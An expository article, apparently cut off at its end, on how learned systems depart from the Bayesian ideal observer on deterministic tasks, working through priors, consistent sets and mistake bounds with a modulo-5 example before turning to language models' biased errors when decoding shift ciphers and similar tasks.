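# How learned systems depart from the Bayesian ideal observer on deterministic tasks

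## The ideal observer, inductive bias and deterministic tasks

An ideal observer is a theoretical system that makes the best possible use of the information available to it. The idea comes from the study of vision and hearing, and researchers now also use it as a benchmark for neural networks and language models. A Bayesian ideal observer starts with beliefs about what is likely and updates them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. When the evidence leaves only one possible answer, the starting beliefs should have no effect on the reply, but language models and people often still lean towards familiar or plausible answers.

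Decoding a shift cipher is a simple deterministic task. The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns *How are you?* into *Ipx bsf zpv?* Anyone who knows the shift can move the letters back. Each coded message then has exactly one correct decoding, and the procedure is the same for an ordinary sentence as for gibberish. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, nevertheless decoded likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones. In one message it decoded the name Annathon as Annabeth, a likelier name that the coded letters rule out.

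### Hypotheses, priors and posteriors

To say exactly what is wrong with that error takes a little probability theory. Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011), in *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, explain the basics with a friend, Sally, who is coughing. She might have a cold, heartburn or lung cancer. Each of these is a hypothesis, one candidate for the unknown thing. The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before anyone hears the cough. The likelihood is the probability of a cough if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over all the hypotheses, and the result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in:

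P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the evidence, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ under consideration. With the tutorial's numbers:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a cough | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Heartburn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Lung cancer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

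The priors are far above the real rates of these illnesses because the example assumes that Sally has exactly one of the three. A cough is slightly more likely with cancer than with a cold, but colds are so much more common that a cold remains the best explanation. The posteriors have to add up to one, so raising the probability of one hypothesis lowers the combined probability of the others.

The same numbers also determine the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of data not yet seen. It is the average of the probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior. If each illness makes Sally cough tomorrow with the same probability as today, her chance of coughing tomorrow is about 0.76. Before today's cough, the same calculation with the priors as weights would have given 0.53.

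If heartburn never caused coughing, its likelihood would be 0, and so would its posterior, however common heartburn was. On a noiseless deterministic task, every likelihood is either 0 or 1, so the evidence rules out some hypotheses, and the remaining hypotheses form the consistent set. If they all imply the same answer to the next question, that answer is a determined answer. It is the same under any prior that gives the consistent set nonzero probability, as shown in the next section.

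### Ideal observer analysis

An ideal observer also needs a loss function. *Ideal Observer Theory* (Kersten and Mamassian, 2009) defines the ideal observer as the one that minimises the expected loss of its decisions, given the priors, the likelihoods and the loss for each kind of mistake. If all wrong answers carry the same loss, the ideal observer chooses the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

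The first applications of the ideal observer were to light. In the early 1940s, as Geisler (1989) recounts in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, Rose and de Vries worked out how bright a spot must be for the best possible detector to tell it from a lit background. Photons arrive at random, so even a perfect detector faces noise, and the threshold rises with the square root of the background's intensity. Researchers on signal detection built the general theory in the 1950s. Geisler extended this work by placing the ideal observer at successive points along the visual pathway, such as behind the eye's optics and then behind the receptors, and measuring how much information each stage loses.

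Geisler thought vision researchers had neglected the ideal observer method partly because people often do worse than the ideal. He considered this a bad reason, since the ideal observer describes the physical limits on performance, not how people perform. When people fall well short of it, some later stage of processing must be losing information. Near-ideal performance can be just as useful to find, because it shows that the later stages are efficient. Kersten and Mamassian cite Horace Barlow's finding that human night vision is so close to the limit that no explanation requiring more than a few photons can be right.

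*The Bayesian boom* describes what researchers usually do after measuring a gap between people's performance and the ideal observer's. They build known limits of the human system into the ideal observer, a few at a time, until its performance is closer to people's. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend a similar use of Bayesian models for AI. They argue that even where a language model only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, its deviations show which behaviour researchers need to explain in terms of the model's internal representations and algorithms.

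Most work on ideal observers concerns noisy tasks, on which even the ideal observer makes mistakes. Without noise it makes none. *Using an ideal observer analysis to investigate the visual perceptual efficiency*, a study of how people recognise emotional expressions, used a program that compared images pixel by pixel. The program scored 100% on clean pictures, which was useless for the study's purpose, so noise was added until the score fell to the target of 58.3%. For the study of priors, however, a task with a perfect ideal score is convenient. Geisler warned that an ideal observer is very hard to construct outside the laboratory, partly because its decisions depend on the prior probability of each stimulus, which nobody knows. Those probabilities aren't needed when the input fully determines the answer. A wrong answer then departs from every Bayesian observer that has the truth among its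 hypotheses, whatever its prior, so the error can't be explained by the experimenter's choice of prior.

The ideal observer has unlimited time and never miscounts, so a learned system may depart from it because it runs short of time or miscounts. Ku and colleagues also point out that a model may fail because of how a question is phrased, even though it has the underlying ability. The pattern of errors therefore matters more than their number. Random errors suggest unreliable execution, whereas errors that tend towards probable sentences suggest a more specific cause.

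### How networks learn and how language models predict

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes the usual procedure, in which a computer draws the weights at random, then adjusts them until the network's outputs on a set of training examples come close to the desired ones. The standard method of adjustment is gradient descent. The computer expresses the error as a single number, the loss, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower it, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats.

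A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. During training, gradient descent raises the probability of the token that actually came next, over an enormous quantity of text. To generate text, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions, but McCoy and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that next-word prediction, by far the longer stage at the time, does more to shape the model's basic character.

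### Why every learner needs a bias

Examples alone do not determine the answer for a case that is not among them. Suppose a lamp is wired in some unknown way to three switches. The switches have eight possible settings, and since the lamp can be on or off at each, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Trying five settings leaves eight rules. At each of the three untried settings, four of those rules turn the lamp on and four leave it off. Trying two more settings leaves two rules, which disagree about the last one. A learner that considers all the rules equally likely therefore has only a 50% chance of predicting the lamp correctly at an untried setting, however many others it has tried.

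*Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts that in 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples, and proved that a learner without any bias cannot do better than memorising. This is now called inductive bias, and the term does not imply error. Whether a particular bias helps depends on the facts. Roberts and Yaida give the extreme example of a Bayesian who assigns a statement a prior of exactly zero and so will never believe it, whatever the evidence. This is absurdly stubborn if the statement is true, but saves effort if it is false.

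That zero is a hard bias, because it removes a hypothesis altogether. A soft bias keeps every hypothesis available but prefers some to others. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) illustrates soft bias with a polynomial that has many terms, with a larger penalty on higher powers of x. The polynomial can fit almost any set of points, but if the points lie on a straight line, the fitted curve will be a straight line, because that is the curve through them with the lowest penalty. Wilson argues that deep networks generalise well for much the same reason. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likewise concludes that in large networks the soft constraints within the hypothesis space matter more than the limits of that space.

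Hard biases still matter in deterministic tasks. If all 256 wirings of the lamp are possible, the results from tried settings never determine the answer for an untried one. They can do so only if something else has shortened the list of possible wirings, such as the information that the lamp depends on a single switch. The ideal observer's list of hypotheses is therefore an inductive bias too, and a learner that disagrees with the observer may simply be working from a longer list.

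A network's inductive bias is harder to identify. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) attributes it to a set of design choices, including the architecture, starting weights, training procedure and loss. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) isolate the effect of the starting weights. They sampled many small artificial languages from a Bayesian model that favours languages with short descriptions, and used them to find starting weights from which a network would quickly learn any language of this sort. On 56 new languages, the network needed roughly as few examples as an explicitly Bayesian learner, while a network with the same architecture and training procedure but random starting weights needed about ten times as many.

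### Rules given and rules inferred

On a deterministic task, the input and the rule determine a single correct output. There are two quite different ways to set such a task.

Some deterministic tasks state the rule and ask the learner to apply it. Examples include decoding a message with a known shift, counting the letters in a list, putting words in alphabetical order, and most of the other tasks that McCoy and colleagues gave to language models. Judging whether an argument is valid is also a task of this kind, since the rules of logic determine the answer and the truth of the conclusion is irrelevant. Ku and colleagues note that people nonetheless tend to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and that language models do the same. Because the rule is given in these tasks, the only unknown is the output, and only one output is compatible with the input.

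The other way is to withhold the rule and supply noiseless examples of it. Suppose a learner sees that *cat* becomes *dbu* and has to encode *dog*. If the code is a shift cipher, the shift must be one and the answer is *eph*. If the code may replace each letter with any other, so long as no two letters share a replacement, the example determines how to encode *act* but leaves many possible answers for *dog*. Even the ideal observer then has to rely on its prior to choose among them, so a learner that answers differently from a particular Bayesian model may only have a different prior. When the examples determine the answer, a different prior can't explain a different answer unless the learner was considering codes that the experimenter had excluded.

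An error on *dog* is therefore more ambiguous than an error in decoding with a known shift, because the learner may have failed to identify the rule or may have identified it and misapplied it.

### Three meanings of "prior"

The word "prior" has three different meanings in this field. One is the prior over hypotheses, which assigns a probability to each candidate explanation before the evidence arrives, as in Sally's case. On a task with an unknown rule, the candidate explanations are rules.

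The output prior is the probability of an output as a piece of text, without regard to the input. McCoy and colleagues use it to analyse language models. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for an input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output), and the second factor is the output prior. They assume only that the problem a model learned to solve has this form and that its behaviour should show traces of it, not that the model carries out the multiplication. In decoding, the output prior is also the prior over hypotheses, because the hypotheses are themselves messages. When the task is to infer an unknown rule, the hypotheses are rules, so the two priors differ. A model might assign the highest probability to a simple arithmetic rule and still favour a wrong answer because that answer is a round number, common in ordinary text.

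A function's network prior is the probability that an untrained network with randomly drawn weights computes that function. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, estimated it by drawing the weights of a small network at random a hundred million times and recording which function the network computed each time. The prior involves no text or training data, and in the networks they studied it strongly favours simple functions.

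Wilson holds that, from a Bayesian point of view, a prior of this sort over functions controls how a network generalises. Gradient descent is not Bayes' rule, so experiments are needed to show whether the prior also controls generalisation in a network trained in the ordinary way. A Bayesian would average the predictions of every setting of the weights that fits the data, whereas gradient descent starts from one random setting and follows one path to one network. Averaged over many starts, the two procedures agree only if training arrives at each function about as often as random draws of the weights would, counting only the draws that fit the data.

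## Why the prior stops mattering when the data fix the answer

On a noiseless deterministic task, Bayes' rule amounts to crossing hypotheses off a list. Suppose a learner has seen several inputs, each with its label, which is the correct output for that input. A rule's likelihood is 1 if it gives all of those labels and 0 if it misses any. Let C be the consistent set, and let P(C) be the sum of the priors of its rules. In the denominator of Bayes' rule every term outside C is zero, and the remaining terms add up to P(C). So

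P(h | data) = P(h) / P(C) if h is in C, and 0 if it is not.

The posterior is the prior restricted to the consistent set and rescaled to sum to one, so if one surviving rule was twice as probable as another before the data, it still is afterward. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) define the posterior this way for learners of yes-or-no rules in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use the same formula for interpolating networks in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, with the network prior in place of P(h).

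For each possible label of a new input, the ideal observer adds up the posteriors of the surviving rules that give that label. If all the surviving rules give the same label, its probability is P(C) / P(C) = 1, where P(C) is the total prior probability of those rules. The prior cancels out, as would any other prior for which P(C) is not zero.

The formula assumes that the choice of inputs carries no information about the rule. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (2026) proves that if the rule and the distribution of the inputs are independent under the prior, they remain independent after the data are observed. A teacher who picks informative examples breaks this assumption, which may shift the odds among the rules that fit the data. But the rules that the data rule out still have probability zero, so if the data determine the answer, it stays the same.

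When the data fix the answer, it also makes no difference how the learner gets from a posterior to an answer. Haussler and colleagues compare a learner that takes a weighted vote among the surviving rules with one that draws a single survivor at random, according to the posterior. They warn that a third learner, which always follows the most probable survivor, can predict badly. If a rule with posterior 0.4 outputs yes and three rules with posterior 0.2 each output no, that learner answers yes, although no has a probability of 0.6. When all the surviving rules give the same answer, all three learners give it too, as does any trained network that computes one of those rules, regardless of how it was trained.

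### An example with 25 rules

There are 25 rules of the form f(x) = ax + b modulo 5, where a, b and x are whole numbers from 0 to 4. "Modulo 5" means keeping only the remainder after division by 5, so that 4 + 3 makes 2. Five of the rules are constant (a = 0) and give the same value for every input. Suppose the learner strongly expects a constant rule, giving each of these five a prior of 0.18 and each of the other twenty a prior of 0.005.

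The true rule is 2x + 1, and the learner first sees that f(1) = 3. Five rules agree with this label:

| Rule | Prior | Posterior after f(1) = 3 | Value at x = 2 | Posterior after f(2) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (constant) | 0.18 | 0.9 | 3 | 0 |
| x + 2 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 4 | 0 |
| 2x + 1 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0 | 1 |
| 3x | 0.005 | 0.025 | 1 | 0 |
| 4x + 4 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 2 | 0 |

The priors of the five rules add up to 0.2, so the constant rule has a posterior of 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9, and the learner confidently predicts that f(2) will also be 3. But the label is 0. Only 2x + 1 gives that value, so its posterior rises from 0.025 to 1. The learner then knows that f(3) = 2 and f(4) = 4, just as it would have with equal priors.

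The strong expectation of a constant rule increased the total surprise of the labels the learner saw while identifying the true rule. The surprise of a label, in bits, is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the learner gave that label just before seeing it. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The label f(1) = 3 had a probability of 0.2 and a surprise of 2.32 bits, and f(2) = 0 had a probability of 0.025 and a surprise of 5.32 bits. The total is 7.64 bits, which equals log₂(1/0.005), the surprise of the true rule under the prior. With equal priors of 0.04, the total would have been 4.64 bits.

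The totals match because probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. The joint probability of the labels is 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005, which is the prior mass of the rules consistent with all of them. Once only the true rule is left, the total surprise equals log₂(1/P(true rule)), whatever order the labels came in.

A learner can be certain of a prediction without knowing the rule. After f(1) = 3 alone, five rules remain, and they disagree about both f(0) and f(2). But f(0) + f(2) equals 1 modulo 5 under all five, because for rules of this form the sum is always twice f(1). The learner therefore knows the sum without knowing either value. Similarly, about 2.6 × 10²² one-to-one replacements of letters fit the earlier example in which *cat* becomes *dbu*, and all of them turn *act* into *bdu*. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the general point that good prediction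 does not require identifying the correct hypothesis first.

### How many mistakes a bad prior can cause

Before the data determine the answer, an unhelpful prior can lead a learner to make mistakes, but only a limited number. Suppose the learner predicts by weighted vote, adding up the posteriors of the rules that predict each label and choosing the label with the largest total. Let W be the total prior mass of the rules not yet ruled out, so that W starts at 1.

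When the vote is wrong, the label it chose had at least as much mass behind it as the correct label. The two together cannot exceed W, so the correct label had at most W/2. Every other rule is now eliminated, so each mistake at least halves W, and after m mistakes W is at most 1/2ᵐ. But the true rule never leaves the consistent set, so W can never fall below P(true rule). Hence

number of mistakes ≤ log₂(1/P(true rule)).

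In the example the bound is 7.64, which guarantees that the learner makes at most seven mistakes. It actually makes at most two, because any two different inputs identify the rule. The bound is loose here because it counts each mistake as one bit, while the confident mistake about f(2) accounted for more than five.

If every rule has the same prior, the bound is the logarithm of the number of rules. This version is known as the Halving Algorithm, and Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, trace the idea to work by Barzdin and Freivalds in the early 1970s. They also show how unequal prior weights allow fewer mistakes on some rules in exchange for more on others. For yes-or-no rules, a weighted vote can guarantee at most Mᵢ mistakes when rule i is true, as long as the sum of 1/2^Mᵢ over all the rules is less than 2. With 25 rules, a learner can guarantee at most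 four mistakes whichever rule is true, or at most two on five favoured rules and five on the other twenty. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that no deterministic method can achieve limits that break this condition when the inputs are varied enough to split the rules in every possible way.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) proves a similar bound on the probability that a Bayesian places on wrong labels. The sum of this probability over an infinite deterministic sequence is at most ln(1/P(true sequence)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the learner gives the correct label probability p, it misplaces 1 − p, which is never greater than ln(1/p), so the total misplaced probability can't exceed the total surprise in natural units. In the modulo-5 example, the learner misplaced 0.8 on the first label and 0.975 on the second, for a total of 1.775, which is below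 the limit of 5.30.

### Solomonoff's prior over all computable rules

These bounds hold only if the list of hypotheses contains the true one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list meant to serve for every problem, consisting of everything a computer program can generate. In the form Hutter gives, the prior of a hypothesis is 1/2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description as a program. By the halving argument, a weighted vote then makes at most K mistakes on a deterministic sequence. If a 100-bit program generates the sequence, the vote makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Hutter adds that for most hypotheses no method can avoid a number of errors roughly proportional to K. He showed earlier, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, that Solomonoff's method makes finitely many errors whenever a predictor that knows the true computable distribution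 does. On a deterministic sequence that predictor makes no errors, so Solomonoff's method makes only finitely many.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses two well-known problems. The first is that the length of the shortest program depends on which universal computer runs it, so different universal computers give different priors and predictions. The second is that no computer can calculate the prior exactly. The paper argues that computable approximations do not help, because they lose the guarantee of eventually getting every computable case right.

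With this list, the data never fix the answer, so the choice of computer never stops mattering. For any finite sequence, some program prints it and then continues with the wrong symbol, and that program survives as a hypothesis. The probability of the correct symbol therefore approaches 1 without reaching it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that the averaged prediction can remain probabilistic even when every hypothesis on the list is deterministic. An experiment on determined answers therefore needs a restricted list, such as the 25 rules, and the learner needs some way to know the restriction.

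### What happens when the prior is merely wrong

Haussler and colleagues analyze a learner's average performance when the true rule is drawn at random from the learner's own prior. The chance of a mistake on the next yes-or-no label is then at most half the label's expected surprise in bits, whether the learner takes a weighted vote of the rules that fit the data so far or follows one of those rules drawn at random. The random choice errs at most twice as often as the vote. Haussler and colleagues also derive a bound that does not depend on the prior. It uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the learner's rules can label in every possible way. If inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, the vote's chance of a mistake on the m-th example is at most d/m. For rules that mark off an upright rectangle in the plane, d is 4, so the chance is at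 most 4% on the hundredth example, whatever the prior.

That result still assumes that the learner's prior matches the way the rule was drawn. For a mismatched prior, Haussler and colleagues bound the expected mistakes by the surprise of a learner with the right prior, plus a penalty for the distance between the two priors. Suppose one of the 25 rules is drawn with equal probabilities. A learner with equal priors has 4.64 bits of surprise in total, while a learner whose prior puts 90% on constant rules averages 6.61, a penalty of about 2 bits. If the rule really is constant nine times out of ten, the second learner averages only 2.99 bits and the first still has 4.64.

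The penalty for a low prior grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar result for a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training examples. The number of examples sufficient for it to generalise well grows with log(1/p), where p is the probability that random weights compute the true function. By their formula, if the true function were a thousand times less probable, the number of examples sufficient for an error rate under 10% would rise by about 69. So even a strong bias against the true function need not prevent learning, as long as p is not zero.

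### When the prior still matters

If a true rule has a prior of zero, no amount of data can raise its probability. Hutter illustrates this with ravens. Suppose an observer considers every proportion of black ravens from 0 to 1 and spreads the prior evenly over them. The hypothesis that all ravens are black then has a prior of zero. After seeing a hundred black ravens, the observer is 99% sure that the next one will be black, but gives only about a 9% chance that the next thousand all will be. The probability that all ravens are black is still zero. If that hypothesis instead gets half of the prior, the same hundred ravens raise its probability to 99%.

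In the modulo-5 example, a learner that considers only constant rules has none left after f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 0, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. A learner may also have a wrong rule that fits. The rule x² + 4x + 3 also gives 3 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. If it is on the learner's list and 2x + 1 is not, the learner will be certain that f(3) = 4, when the true value is 2. A trained network can be in a similar position if training has in effect limited it to the rules in its training data.

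When several rules on the list fit the data but give different answers, the prediction depends on the prior. For example, of the 125 rules of the form qx² + ax + b, five fit the two labels, and each gives a different value for f(3). A third label would leave only one of these rules.

The remaining exception is when labels may be wrong. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of error, independently of the others, and the four wrong values are equally likely. A rule then has a likelihood of 0.9 for each label it agrees with and 0.025, instead of zero, for each label it disagrees with. After f(1) = 3 and f(2) = 0, the true rule, 2x + 1, has agreed twice and scores 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.00405. The constant rules 3 and 0 have each agreed once, and each scores 0.18 × 0.9 × 0.025, which is also 0.00405. Once the smaller scores of the other rules are included, the true rule has a posterior of only about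 31%, and 0, 2 and 3 are equally probable values for f(3). With equal priors, the true rule's posterior would have been 81%.

The prior matters again, but more examples reduce its influence. A third label, f(3) = 2, multiplies the odds of 2x + 1 against each of the two constant rules by 0.9/0.025 = 36. The rule 2x + 1 is now favored 36 to 1 over each of its leading rivals, including the constant rule 2, and its posterior is about 92%. When labels are noisy, a contradicting example makes a rule less likely instead of eliminating it, as it would with noiseless labels, and the size of the reduction depends on how much error the learner expects.

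Pure elimination is risky when labels can be wrong, because one wrong label eliminates the true rule. Littlestone and Warmuth point out that the Halving Algorithm will then eventually eliminate every rule it has. Their own algorithm reduces the weight of a rule that errs instead of removing it. If it halves the weight each time, it makes at most about 2.4 times as many mistakes as the sum of the number of labels the best rule gets wrong and the logarithm of the number of rules. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* proves that when the truth is also missing from the list of rules, a Bayesian learner can make more errors than the best classifier it is considering, even with unlimited data.

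### Two kinds of experiment

To learn about a learner's prior, an experimenter should ask a question whose answer the data don't determine. For example, the experimenter could show the learner only f(1) = 3 and ask for f(2). A learner that expects constant rules will say 3, while one with equal priors has no reason to prefer any of the five values. How precisely the answer reveals the prior depends on how the learner chooses. If it always gives the most probable value, an answer of 3 is compatible with a posterior of 0.9 or of 0.3. If it picks values in proportion to their posteriors, the experimenter can estimate those proportions by asking repeatedly or, with a language model, by reading the output probabilities directly.

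To test the inference itself, the experimenter adds the label f(2) = 0 and asks for f(3). Every Bayesian that trusts the labels and whose hypotheses are the 25 rules must now answer 2. The two experiments work best on the same learner, because inferring a prior from open questions assumes that the learner combines it correctly with the evidence, and the determined questions test that assumption. If a learner answers 3 to the open question and still answers 3 after a label rules out the constant rule, its expectation of constant rules is affecting an answer that the data alone should determine.

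Such a departure can have several causes:

- The learner may allow for wrong labels. This is often sensible, since ordinary text and speech contain mistakes, and a language model may treat an odd coded letter as a slip. With the priors of the example, a learner that assumes an error rate above 10% does best to prefer a constant rule after two labels. Its errors should lean towards answers with high priors and become rarer with each further example.
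- It may not have enough computation to find the surviving rule. Checking 25 rules is easy, but for some families, such as parity (whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd), a rule that the data fix can still take very long to find. More time or training should then help without any new examples.
- The true rule may be missing from its list. More examples of the same rule will then not help, and the answers may follow some other rule that fits the labels, as with x² + 4x + 3.
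- It may represent the problem in an unsuitable way. Modulo 5, the number after 4 is 0, but a learner that treats them as the two ends of a scale will see a jump where the rule takes a single step. Its errors should change when the experimenter replaces the digits with other symbols or writes the question differently.

These causes can occur together, and limited computation may itself reduce the number of rules a learner considers. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell the causes apart, which requires a series of questions that vary the number of examples, the time allowed and the notation separately.

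When the data fix the answer, a correct answer is weak evidence about method, because any method that finds a rule consistent with the data will produce it. In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev distinguish the claim that Bayesian inference describes the problem a mind solves from the narrower claim that the mind applies Bayes' rule to solve it. If a method that uses the rule and one that doesn't give the same outputs, they count those outputs as support for neither method. They recommend simple tasks with many conditions, such as judging the tilt of a striped patch under all 64 combinations of four priors, four reward schemes and four contrast levels. In studies of how confident people are in such judgements, models that compare the strength of the evidence with a threshold have so far fitted better than models that apply Bayes' rule, though Xue and Rahnev call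 these findings preliminary.

### Can a Bayesian account fit anything?

Explaining a wrong answer by an assumed error rate invites an old objection. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis argue that researchers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the value placed on each outcome so freely that Bayesian models of the mind become unfalsifiable. If a model doesn't match a person's answers, a different prior will usually make it fit.

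Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, note that a Bayesian observer's best response in a perceptual task depends on the prior, the likelihood and the loss only through their product. If one observer assigns a stimulus twice the prior and half the likelihood that another does, the two will respond identically, and no amount of data from that task alone can tell them apart.

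When the data determine the answer, any rule that gives a different answer has a likelihood of zero, and no prior can compensate for that. But a defender of the Bayesian account can still make the likelihood positive by assuming a nonzero error rate. In the example, an assumed error rate of 12% is enough to make a constant rule the most probable one after two labels, so a learner that gives that rule's answer looks rational. If researchers may choose the error rate after seeing the learner's answers, a question with a determined answer no longer tests the Bayesian account.

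Modellers must fix both the prior and the likelihood beforehand. Acerbi and colleagues list several sources of constraint: a theory of the noise's source, a reward scheme that sets the loss, and measurements from separate experiments or conditions. For a task with rules, the open questions can supply the prior. The likelihood can come from the instructions, if they say every label is correct, or from the actual error rate in the learner's training examples. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* reaches a more optimistic conclusion than most earlier work, proving that under broad conditions behaviour does, in principle, reveal the prior and the likelihood. It also finds that reliable recovery often requires data at several noise levels, which an experimenter could create here by mislabelling a known share of the examples.

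An error rate assumed to explain one of a learner's answers also predicts its other answers. With the example's priors, a learner that expects 10% of labels to be wrong should give 2x + 1 a probability of about 31% after two correct labels and about 92% after three. If its confidence stays near 31% after the third, the 10% rate doesn't explain its error, and a different rate chosen to fit the new answer would have to fit the earlier ones too.

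## Language models decoding ciphers and counting

In the modulo-5 example, the labels could be wrong. A coded message in an experiment contains no mistakes, but a language model may misread it, and even a small chance of misreading lets the prior affect the answer again. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) derived predictions from this idea and tested them on five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it, and the "embers" are the traces it leaves in tasks that call for a fixed procedure. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores below don't describe current systems. The next section covers o1 and later models.

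### How the output prior gets back in

The most probable output is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output), where P(output) is the output prior. In decoding, P(input | output) is the probability of the coded letters if a particular sentence was the original message. For an exact cipher, this probability is 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for every other, so the output prior should have no effect.

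A language model has to learn the likelihood from examples, and networks rarely assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Several sentences therefore have a nonzero likelihood, and the output prior helps to choose among them. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was probable text, and that their errors would tend towards probable text.

One of GPT-4's errors shows how little misreading this takes. GPT-4 wrote *changed* for *chanted* in a sentence that should have read *Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons*. Suppose, for illustration, that *changed* is 10,000 times more likely than *chanted* at this point in the sentence, and that the model misreads each letter with probability 0.01, taking it for any of the other 25 with equal probability.

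The two words differ only in their fifth letter, where the coded text has the letter for t. That reading has a probability of 0.99 if the word was *chanted* and 0.01/25 = 0.0004 if it was *changed*, so the evidence favours *chanted* by 0.99/0.0004, or 2,475 to 1. The output prior favours *changed* by 10,000 to 1. This makes *changed* about four times as probable overall, and the model gets the word wrong.

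| Chance of misreading a letter | Evidence for *chanted* | Result with the output prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,475 to 1 | *changed*, by about 4 to 1 |
| 0.0025 | 9,975 to 1 | about even |
| 0.001 | 24,975 to 1 | *chanted*, by about 2.5 to 1 |
| 0 | no limit | *chanted*, with certainty |

With these numbers, the answer changes from the unusual word to the common one when the model misreads more than about one letter in 400. A model that reads 99% of letters correctly can therefore still replace an unusual word with a common one.

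By the same arithmetic, an answer with two wrong letters has to overcome odds of 2,475 × 2,475, or about six million to 1. So a model that reads the code fairly well should make errors close to the correct answer. As its reading gets worse, its answers should differ more from the correct one, and if it can't read the code at all, it can only produce whatever its prior favours.

In the 2023 version of the study, McCoy and colleagues counted the single-letter changes needed to turn GPT-4's answers into the correct sentences, which were about 99 characters long. The average was 3.4 changes with a shift of 13, which GPT-4 handled fairly well, and 68.4 with a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode at all. Some of its answers with a shift of 10 were famous quotations. For a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to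 be" speech.

The *chanted* error could also have come from copying a letter without shifting it. A shift of 13 turns t into g, so copying the fifth coded letter would give *changed*. But copying doesn't explain GPT-4's other errors of this kind. It decoded *owl* as *own* in *a bridge of their owl*, *otters* as *others*, and *beige* as *big* in *beige responsibility*.

These sentences came from a test designed to produce such errors. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with a grammatical but unlikely word, at most two letter changes away. Both GPT models gave the original, more likely word more often than the correct one. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes how a model might make this kind of error even after decoding each letter correctly, working out S, T, A and Z but answering *STAY*.

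### Changing only the probability of the answer

For the main experiments, McCoy and colleagues began with 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news site. To make less probable versions, they used another language model, RoBERTa, to replace some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length that kept the sentence grammatical. They then shuffled the words of these versions, leaving the first and last in place, to get a third set that was less probable still. One sentence went through these stages:

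- *Are they now building a bridge of their own?*
- *Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?*
- *Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?*

GPT-2, an older model, estimated how probable each sentence was. The average log probability fell from −58 for the news sentences to −86 and then −145 for the other two sets (values closer to zero mean likelier text). The coded versions had similar averages, between −303 and −307, and the three sets had the same average length in letters and in tokens. The same procedure decodes all three sets, so an ideal observer would score 100% on each.

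The models received a description of the task, plus one worked example if the instructions might be ambiguous, and had to answer directly. The scores below are GPT-4's on the most and least probable answers, and those for Pig Latin and acronyms come from the 2023 version.

| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
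| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Pig Latin, a children's code, moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds *-ay*, so *frogs* becomes *ogsfray*. In the last task, the answer was always a real word, either a common one such as *STOPPED* or a rare one such as *GAMELIN*. GPT-4 answered *GAMENIL* instead of *GAMELIN*.

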